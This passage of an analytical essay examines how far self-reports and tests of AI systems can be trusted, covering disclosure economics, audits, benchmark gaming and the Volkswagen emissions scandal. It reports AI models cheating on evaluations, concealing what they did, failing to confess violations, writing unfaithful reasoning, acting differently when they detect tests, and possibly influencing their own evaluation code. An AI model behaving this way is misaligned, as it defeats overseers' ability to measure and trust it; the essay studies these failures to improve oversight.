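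### When silence gives the seller away

A party with good news can make it credible by letting others check it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that the ability to check claims can also force parties to disclose bad news. In their models, a seller may stay silent but cannot lie, for example because buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses.

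In a simple example, three vendors have systems that score 90, 60 and 30 on a test, and each vendor knows its own score. A buyer knows the three scores but not which vendor has which, and pays for each system according to its expected score.

1. If every vendor stays silent, the buyer expects 60 from each. The vendor with 90 does better by publishing.
2. The buyer now expects a silent vendor to have either 60 or 30, which averages 45. The vendor with 60 therefore publishes too.
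3. The only vendor left has 30, so staying silent no longer hides anything.

Economists call this unravelling, and it breaks down if disclosure harms the vendor enough. Suppose a vendor loses the equivalent of 20 points by publishing a checkable result, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets. The best vendor still publishes, since the 70 it is left with is more than it could get by staying silent. The middle vendor would be left with 40 after publishing but gets 45 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and the worst vendor is also judged to be a 45.

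It also breaks down if buyers do not know whether the seller has a result to hide, a problem that Dye (1985) analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose each vendor has only a 50% chance of having run the test. Vendors that scored 90 or 60 still publish. The silent vendors are now a mix of untested ones, which average 60, and tested ones that scored 30. There are three times as many untested ones, so the buyer expects a score of 52.5 from a silent vendor. A vendor that scored 30 therefore raises the buyer's estimate of it by 22.5 points by staying silent.

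Buyers must also be sceptical when they receive no report, and people often aren't. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people who received no report overestimated the hidden number on average, and senders took advantage of this by withholding low numbers.

AI developers often have Dye's excuse. When a system card leaves out a well-known benchmark, the model may have done badly on it, or the developer may never have run it. Requiring every developer to run certain tests would remove this excuse and let readers treat a missing score as a bad one. The scores would still have to be checkable, because a number that nobody can reproduce could be made up and so is not disclosure in Grossman and Milgrom's sense.

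OpenAI's August report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini noted, and the company did not respond to her question about it. Nobody doubts that OpenAI has the prompt, so Dye's excuse doesn't apply. That makes the omission more suspicious than a missing benchmark score, but it does not prove that the prompt was damaging. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not regard changes to the prompt as an important security measure, and the company may also see a disadvantage in publishing it.

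### Random checks and penalties

Checking every report is often too expensive. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who must pay to find out how well a borrower's project has done. In the basic contract, the investor checks only when the borrower reports doing too badly to repay in full. The investor therefore pays to check the reports that would benefit the borrower if false. For a safety test, that means checking reported passes more than reported failures.

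Townsend also showed that checking at random can be cheaper than checking every such report. How often is enough depends on what a lie is worth. Let *G* be the gain from a false pass and *F* the penalty on top of losing that gain. If an auditor checks a share *p* of passes and always catches a false one, lying brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* on average, compared with nothing for an honest failure. Truth is the better choice when

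*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*)

If a false pass is worth $10 million and the penalty is $40 million, the auditor must check more than 20% of passes. If each check catches only half of the false passes, the figure rises to 40%. A small company that could pay at most $2.5 million before going bankrupt would need checks on more than 80% of its passes, assuming the checks catch every false pass. If a false pass is worth $1 billion to a large developer, a $40 million penalty requires checks on more than 96%.

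When developers expect enough checks to make honesty their better option, readers can treat *m* as close to zero, and even unchecked passes regain most of the ratio of 9.5. Of the arrangements here, only this one makes favourable self-reports trustworthy in bulk. It fails if the developer can predict which results the auditor will check, or if the auditor compares the report only with files that the developer could have altered. In either case, the checks catch almost nothing, and no value of *p* is high enough to deter misreporting.

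Audits can reduce false reporting without eliminating it. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied village road projects in Indonesia, where officials could overstate what they had spent. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing expenditure, the gap between reported spending and independent engineers' estimates of each road's cost, by about eight percentage points. A good deal of money still went missing, and officials hired more of their own relatives, which was harder to punish.

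The evidence for AI laboratories is so far only anecdotal. In its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for intrusions, and the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth intrusion. The company found them in August while compiling material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents, as SecurityWeek also reports. Preparing for an outside check improved the company's own account, even though nobody had threatened a penalty and METR had not yet found anything.

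### What models report about themselves

Penalties that work on a company may not work on a model, but developers can change what training rewards. Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its answer, the model writes a "confession", a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Another language model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it. The researchers expect the model to be honest as long as admitting a fault is an easier way to get a high honesty score than covering it up.

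On average across the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be 44% if the model misbehaved in 10% of cases, and 10% if it misbehaved in 44%. OpenAI could calculate the 4.4% because it had designed the tests to provoke particular faults and could detect them without relying on the confessions. From the confessions alone, it could have counted the violations the model admitted but not the ones it left out.

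Research on introspection has the same requirement. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as a particular word, into a running Claude model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. A "yes" from this model was therefore strong evidence of an insertion, but a "no" was very weak evidence against one, because it was only about 1.25 times as likely without an insertion as with one (roughly 100% against 80%). Lindsey could establish this only because he knew what he had inserted.

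The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be an incomplete record of how it reached its conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. They compared answers with and without the hint to find cases in which the model had evidently used it, then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but readers could not tell from the reasoning alone.

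This affects how far readers can rely on Anthropic's account of its 2026 intrusions. Anthropic thinks the models mostly acted on a false belief, and it bases this largely on their written reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then argued itself into believing that it was in a simulation, and published the package. The first remark counts against the model, so there is little reason to doubt that it had considered that the internet might be real. The later reasoning excuses what the model did next, so it needs more support. The transcript cannot show whether the belief in a simulation caused the attack or merely accompanied it. An outside evaluator could test this by running the same task in a properly sealed environment, telling the model in some runs that it has internet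 access and in others that it has none, and comparing what it does. Anthropic says that the different prompt might have changed Claude's behaviour, and it plans to give METR access to the models as well as the transcripts.

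## How a developer can shape its own results

A company can raise its model's score considerably without falsifying anything. It can choose the test, the version of the model, the number of attempts, the settings, how answers are graded and which results to publish, and it may have early access to the questions. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. Seventeen gave no information about how the evaluators were selected or paid, and the average score for describing the evaluators' access and resources was 0.35 out of 2.

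### The choice of test

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's own evaluation data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8.

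Publishing its models' perplexity figures helps OpenAI's competitors, so its proposal to use perplexity as a measure of intelligence is more than self-promotion. But the choice of measure affects how fast OpenAI appears to be progressing. Perplexity captures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

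Comparisons between companies are even harder because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cut the same text into 10% fewer tokens, GPT-4's error per token would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01 even if the model predicted the text just as well, because the same total error would be divided among fewer tokens. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

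### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, which surprised some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it.

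According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. Epoch was still finishing that set in January 2025, after OpenAI had published its score on the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that Epoch should have negotiated harder, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

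No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer that has seen a test can benefit from it without training on it. It can collect training material on the same topics, or try several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the test.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested then, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of problems.

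Epoch later added a harder tier of problems that allowed a better check of whether OpenAI's access had inflated its score. OpenAI could see 28 of the problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept 20 to itself. In January 2026, Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the comparison could miss a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

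### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard. Meta's announcement mentioned that the version it had entered was an "experimental" one tuned for conversation. The public could not download that version. The organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. The version Meta released ranked around 32nd.

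In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The leaderboard's organisers let some providers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

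Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few votes. They identified the private variants partly from self-reports, by asking the models which company had made them. According to TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* (2025), the organisers did not dispute the preliminary findings when the researchers shared them.

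Selection alone can raise a published score. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1200, and publishes only the highest result. Singh and colleagues' own entries had 95% confidence intervals of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 1215. The chance that all ten results fall below 1200 is about one in a thousand, so the published score will almost always be too high.

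| Equally good variants entered | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%, which is a small difference in quality but can matter more for rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap between identical copies would arise by chance about one time in four.

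The researchers' simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. With a standard error of 10 points, luck would add only about 15 points for 10 variants and 19 for 20. Most of the gain must therefore come from real differences between the variants, unless the simulated scores are based on far fewer votes.

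The organisers made a similar objection in their reply, comparing the argument to calling a basketball league's best shooter overrated because he comes from the same distribution as the other players. They were right that choosing the best of several different variants often finds a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten will score about 34 points above the average, and only about 7 of those points will come from noise.

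But a company that enters ten variants still has an advantage over one that enters a single model, and the published score still includes the luck that helped the chosen variant come first. If the organisers scored that variant only on votes cast after the choice, the expected inflation from luck would be zero. Pooling the private votes with an equal number of new ones would only halve it.

Singh and colleagues asked the organisers to publish every score, including scores for private variants, and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. The organisers replied that any provider could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not try. They promised to revise how they select models for votes. The project has since become a company that sells evaluations to model developers, including some that it ranks.

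### Settings

Even with the test and the model fixed, a company has to decide how to run the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 11 of the tasks would not run on its systems. The model solved 63.7% of the remaining 489, or 62.3% of all 500 if the other 11 count as failures. When Anthropic let the model make several attempts at each task and used another model to choose which one to submit, the score on the 489 tasks rose to 70.3%.

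Anthropic disclosed these details, and each figure measures something worth knowing. A customer who can run several attempts may well care most about the last figure. But a reader who compares 70.3% with a competitor's single-attempt score will credit the model with an advantage that came from the settings. OpenAI reported results for a different subset of 477 tasks.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

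A company has the most control over its results when it defines the measure, computes it and reports the result. Sometimes nobody outside the company can do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by those companies.

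In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none at AL5.

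Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. An outsider can judge whether the scale makes sense, but would need the internal records to rate the same work again. Internal records would also be needed to check Anthropic's figure for the share of research computing power devoted to safety, which was about 6% in a single week in July.

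The index can still provide some evidence about the trend, even if Claude tends to describe ordinary assisted work as "led" by AI. The February figure was no higher than 1%, so Claude can have made this mistake for at most 1% of all work that month. If its error rate stayed the same, such mistakes explain very little of the 26%. But the error rate may have changed. As more work moves up to AL3, there are more borderline cases that a lenient rater could push into AL4. A change in the rating model or in what employees write down could also raise the figure.

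It is also hard to say which way Anthropic would want to distort the result. A high figure helps the company promote Claude to customers and investors as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But it also makes regulation more likely and could suggest that Anthropic is close to limits in its own safety policy. Readers therefore have less reason to assume exaggeration than with a sales claim, but they cannot treat the index as an admission against Anthropic's interest.

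Outside evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw internal benchmark scores, staff surveys and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to long quotations by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work. This fits the general picture in the R&D Automation Index but does not confirm the 26% figure.

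Anthropic could redact METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other companies go faster.

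Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. That is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR was willing to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

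### Systems that can treat auditors differently

A company can also leave the test unchanged but make its product behave differently for the auditor than for everyone else. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognised the official emissions test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

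*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) studies how far an auditor can protect itself by choosing its questions carefully. For example, an auditor might submit a thousand applicants to a lender's approval model and compare the approval rates of two groups. The auditor can require the model to keep giving the same answers for those applicants, but the lender may change how it treats everyone else.

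If the lender uses a simple rule, such as an income cut-off, a few well-chosen questions will reveal most of its other decisions. But a model flexible enough to fit any data can match all thousand answers and still treat every other applicant differently. Godinot and colleagues proved that, for such models, an auditor estimating a property such as the gap in approval rates can do no better than choosing questions at random. They also found in experiments that models with greater capacity were harder to audit. Modern AI systems are very flexible, so choosing questions carefully offers little protection against manipulation on its own.

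An auditor can do better with information the company lacks. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues considered an auditor who already knows the correct answers to some questions. A company that changes its answers to look fair will often have to make some wrong, and the auditor may notice the loss of accuracy.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants and the lender actually approves 60% of one and 40% of the other. To hide the gap, it must approve another 100 people in the second group. If the auditor knows that all 100 would fail to repay, the lender's accuracy over the thousand applicants falls by 10 percentage points. If the auditor treats a drop of more than 3 points as suspicious, the lender can change only 30 answers without raising suspicion, which reduces the apparent gap from 20 points to 14.

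Checking a company's answers against the auditor's own data works only if those data are private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed that a company can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset, because it knows what the auditor expects to see. An auditor can also send questions through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company cannot tell which ones come from the auditor. That does not help if the model detects a test, which can happen even if the company never chose it.

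### Gaming, pressure and honest choice

The same inflated score can have different causes. A manager might enter ten variants on a leaderboard to publish a lucky result. Or ten teams might each enter one in good faith, and the marketing department naturally reports the highest score. Either way, the expected inflation is 15 points and a reader should discount the score by that amount, but the cause matters when deciding what to do about the inflation.

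Penalties and records kept by someone other than the company can reduce deliberate gaming. If a leaderboard publishes a log of every entry, a company cannot quietly drop its worse results. Penalties need an explicit rule to enforce. Chatbot Arena permitted private testing, so it is hard to call Meta's testing of 27 variants cheating.

Optimising for a score can distort it even when everyone follows the rules. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training copies of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Chatbot Arena's organisers objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the leaderboard itself, so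 the size of the effect on the leaderboard is uncertain.

Engineers who keep whatever changes raise a score will gradually fit their model to the test, even if nobody intends it. Penalties are of little use because there is no misconduct to punish. New questions and held-back ones, like Epoch's, work better because a model that has only adapted to the old questions will do worse on them.

A developer's honest choices between defensible methods are the hardest influence on results to eliminate, because someone has to make them. Anthropic's estimates of how much its models speed up its own research depend on several such choices. One is how to measure productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Another is how to estimate how much faster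 research goes when researchers become more productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain. The author guesses that a gain of about 5-fold would be enough, so a 4-fold gain would already come close.

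Neither penalties nor new data would settle that disagreement quickly. A company can reduce the problem by committing to a method before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick the most convenient one afterwards. If experts disagree about the method, the company can publish the result under each of the main alternatives. If Anthropic had reported its estimate under both the 5-fold and the 40-fold assumptions, readers could have seen that its reassuring conclusion depended on the 40-fold one.

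## When the system under test affects the measurement

The system under test can affect the measurement, so a developer could leave every decision about a test to an outside auditor and still get a misleading result. The system may behave differently when someone is measuring it, or interfere with the program that computes its score, which it may have helped to write.

### Volkswagen's test mode

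Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on only during official tests. In a statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that its staff had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new US limits on nitrogen oxides and appeal to buyers. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives in place, using a published sequence of speeds, and the engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence.

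In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads and that the strain was breaking parts. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and they added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, because nobody turns it when a car is on rollers.

The measurements that exposed the scheme came from a US study that the research organisation ICCT commissioned to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and another 5 to 20 times as much. In tests on rollers at a California state laboratory, both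 had emitted about half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars as Volkswagens. The third car met the standard on every kind of route except hills, so road driving in general could not easily explain the high emissions of the other two.

The road tests revealed a gap between on-road and laboratory emissions but not its cause. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests to its oversight in September 2015. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment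 used in the original road tests.

A language model can also behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and the model can become sensitive to signs of a test in the process. An auditor will then find no test-detecting function in the source code and no record of anyone approving one, and the developer's staff may sincerely deny the problem exists. However, the auditor can rerun the model thousands of times with small changes to the prompt, which is much easier than driving a car around California, as the emissions researchers did.

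### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) includes a change of behaviour in its definition, but Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, distinguish between the ability to tell tests from real use and any tendency to act on it. The distinction is useful because a model that recognises every test but behaves as it would in real use still gives accurate results.

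One way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to look for mentions of it in what the model writes. Li and colleagues describe an early case in which Claude 3 Opus remarked during a task that someone might have inserted a sentence "to test if I was paying attention". They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

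How often a model reasons about being tested depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs designed to provoke scheming. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the summary of a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), gives 1–2% for the same model. Counting written remarks also underestimates awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

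Another way is to ask the models. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

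These figures probably overstate how often models recognise tests in practice, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. But they rely on the models having answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. The comparison also depends on where the examples of real use came from. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Differences in which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models.

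Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the earlier formula for the value of a pass, *m* was the share of failures that the measured party turned into passes. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and this leads it to pass a quarter of the recognised tests it would otherwise have failed. Then *m* is 0.2. If compliant and non-compliant models both do this, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9.5 to 3.4, even though the auditor ran the test and published every result.

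Researchers measure how much behaviour changes by varying what the model believes about its situation, most simply by telling it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose awareness shows up as a marker in its output. The marker became more common when the prompt said that the scenario was an evaluation. It fell close to zero on every dataset when the prompt said that the scenario was not an evaluation, but saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time, so an auditor who tells a model that it is in deployment may not remove its suspicion that it is being evaluated.

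Researchers can also strengthen or suppress the patterns inside a model that are associated with recognising a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing these patterns modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Hobbhahn describes other experiments in which removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

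These experiments suggest that test scores make at least some models look safer than they are. They do not show exactly how much safer, because suppressing one internal pattern may disturb others, including some that make a model cautious. A useful control is to disturb unrelated patterns by the same amount and see whether behaviour also gets worse.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has recognised that nothing there has real consequences. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for most of its models' break-ins in 2026, saying that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

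### Acting on the scorer

A model can also raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, sees models cheating more and learning to tell when they are being evaluated.

METR ran into this in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is not how long the agent itself can run.

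METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
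|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the scoring rule can make so much difference. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at each of three lengths. It honestly solves 80 of the two-hour tasks, 55 of the eight-hour tasks and 20 of the 32-hour tasks, and it cheats on 10, 20 and 45 of them respectively. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 55% at eight hours to 20% at 32 hours, crossing 50% at about 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate falls only from 75% to 65% over the same range, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task and has to be extrapolated. If the rate keeps falling by five percentage points with each doubling of task length, it reaches 50% at 256 hours. The two results differ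 so much because the agent cheated most on the long tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%.

METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

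All three estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, because an exploit it missed counts as a success under every rule. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much the model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The trend is outside OpenAI's control, but the scores are self-reports, so the cheating made METR more dependent on the company it was evaluating.

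METR drew some reassurance from how obvious the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, which suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that determining whether a model is behaving better or hiding more requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

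### Helping to build the test

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Developers now use their models to write and repair software, which can include evaluation software. Anthropic disclosed in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. According to a passage quoted by Peter Wildeford and reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic recognised in the card that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

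Anthropic disclosed only that the model had an opportunity to interfere. But the definition of a self-report depends on opportunity, so results from that infrastructure are partly the model's self-report unless someone else has checked the code. The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises Anthropic for largely dismissing the risk because it had found no evidence of danger. If that finding came from evaluations the model helped debug, it cannot establish whether those evaluations worked.

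This kind of influence is easier to check than a change in behaviour, because it leaves a record in the code. A person, or a model from another company, can review every change. Engineers can also run the scoring program on old transcripts whose correct grades they already know, and see whether it still gives those grades. If the developer keeps the earlier version of the evaluation software, an auditor can run both versions and investigate any difference in the scores. These checks don't require anyone to decide whether the model meant harm, and they would also catch honest mistakes.

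### Whether influence requires intent

Suppose someone puts a thermometer at 20°C into a small cup of water at 10°C, and the water takes nine times as much heat to warm by one degree as the thermometer does. Both settle at 11°C. The reading is correct, but the water was a degree colder before the thermometer went in. Similarly, a safety score can accurately describe how a model behaves in tests and still be wrong about how it behaves elsewhere. The thermometer case is simpler because the water has no intentions and anyone who knows the physics can subtract the extra degree.

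A pupil who guesses that the examiner awards a mark for every technical term will fill an essay with technical terms to get a high mark. The mark will overstate what the pupil understands, even though the pupil tells no lies and may not think of this as cheating. The examiner can't correct the mark by a fixed amount, because they don't know how much the guess helped, and if the marking scheme changes, the pupil may guess the new one.

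A model trained for high scores can learn to attend to what an evaluator seems to want, without necessarily wanting to score well, because training reinforces whatever earned high scores. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic, or more ready to go along with what people seem to expect, appeared to get better at detecting signs of an evaluation. In GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features related to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. Evaluation awareness alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is scheming.

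A system can influence its measurement without intent, although intent can decide what happens to the people responsible. The Volkswagen case ended in criminal charges because the engineers knew what their software was for, and a supervisor who approved it effectively told staff not to get caught. An AI auditor needs to know whether the distortion will stay the same after the test changes. A correction that works for a habit left over from training may fail if the model can infer what the auditor has changed and adapt to it.

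### What a test can still establish

Testing a capable model can still be useful even if it can recognise tests, exploit scorers and alter evaluation code, because some conclusions do not depend on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

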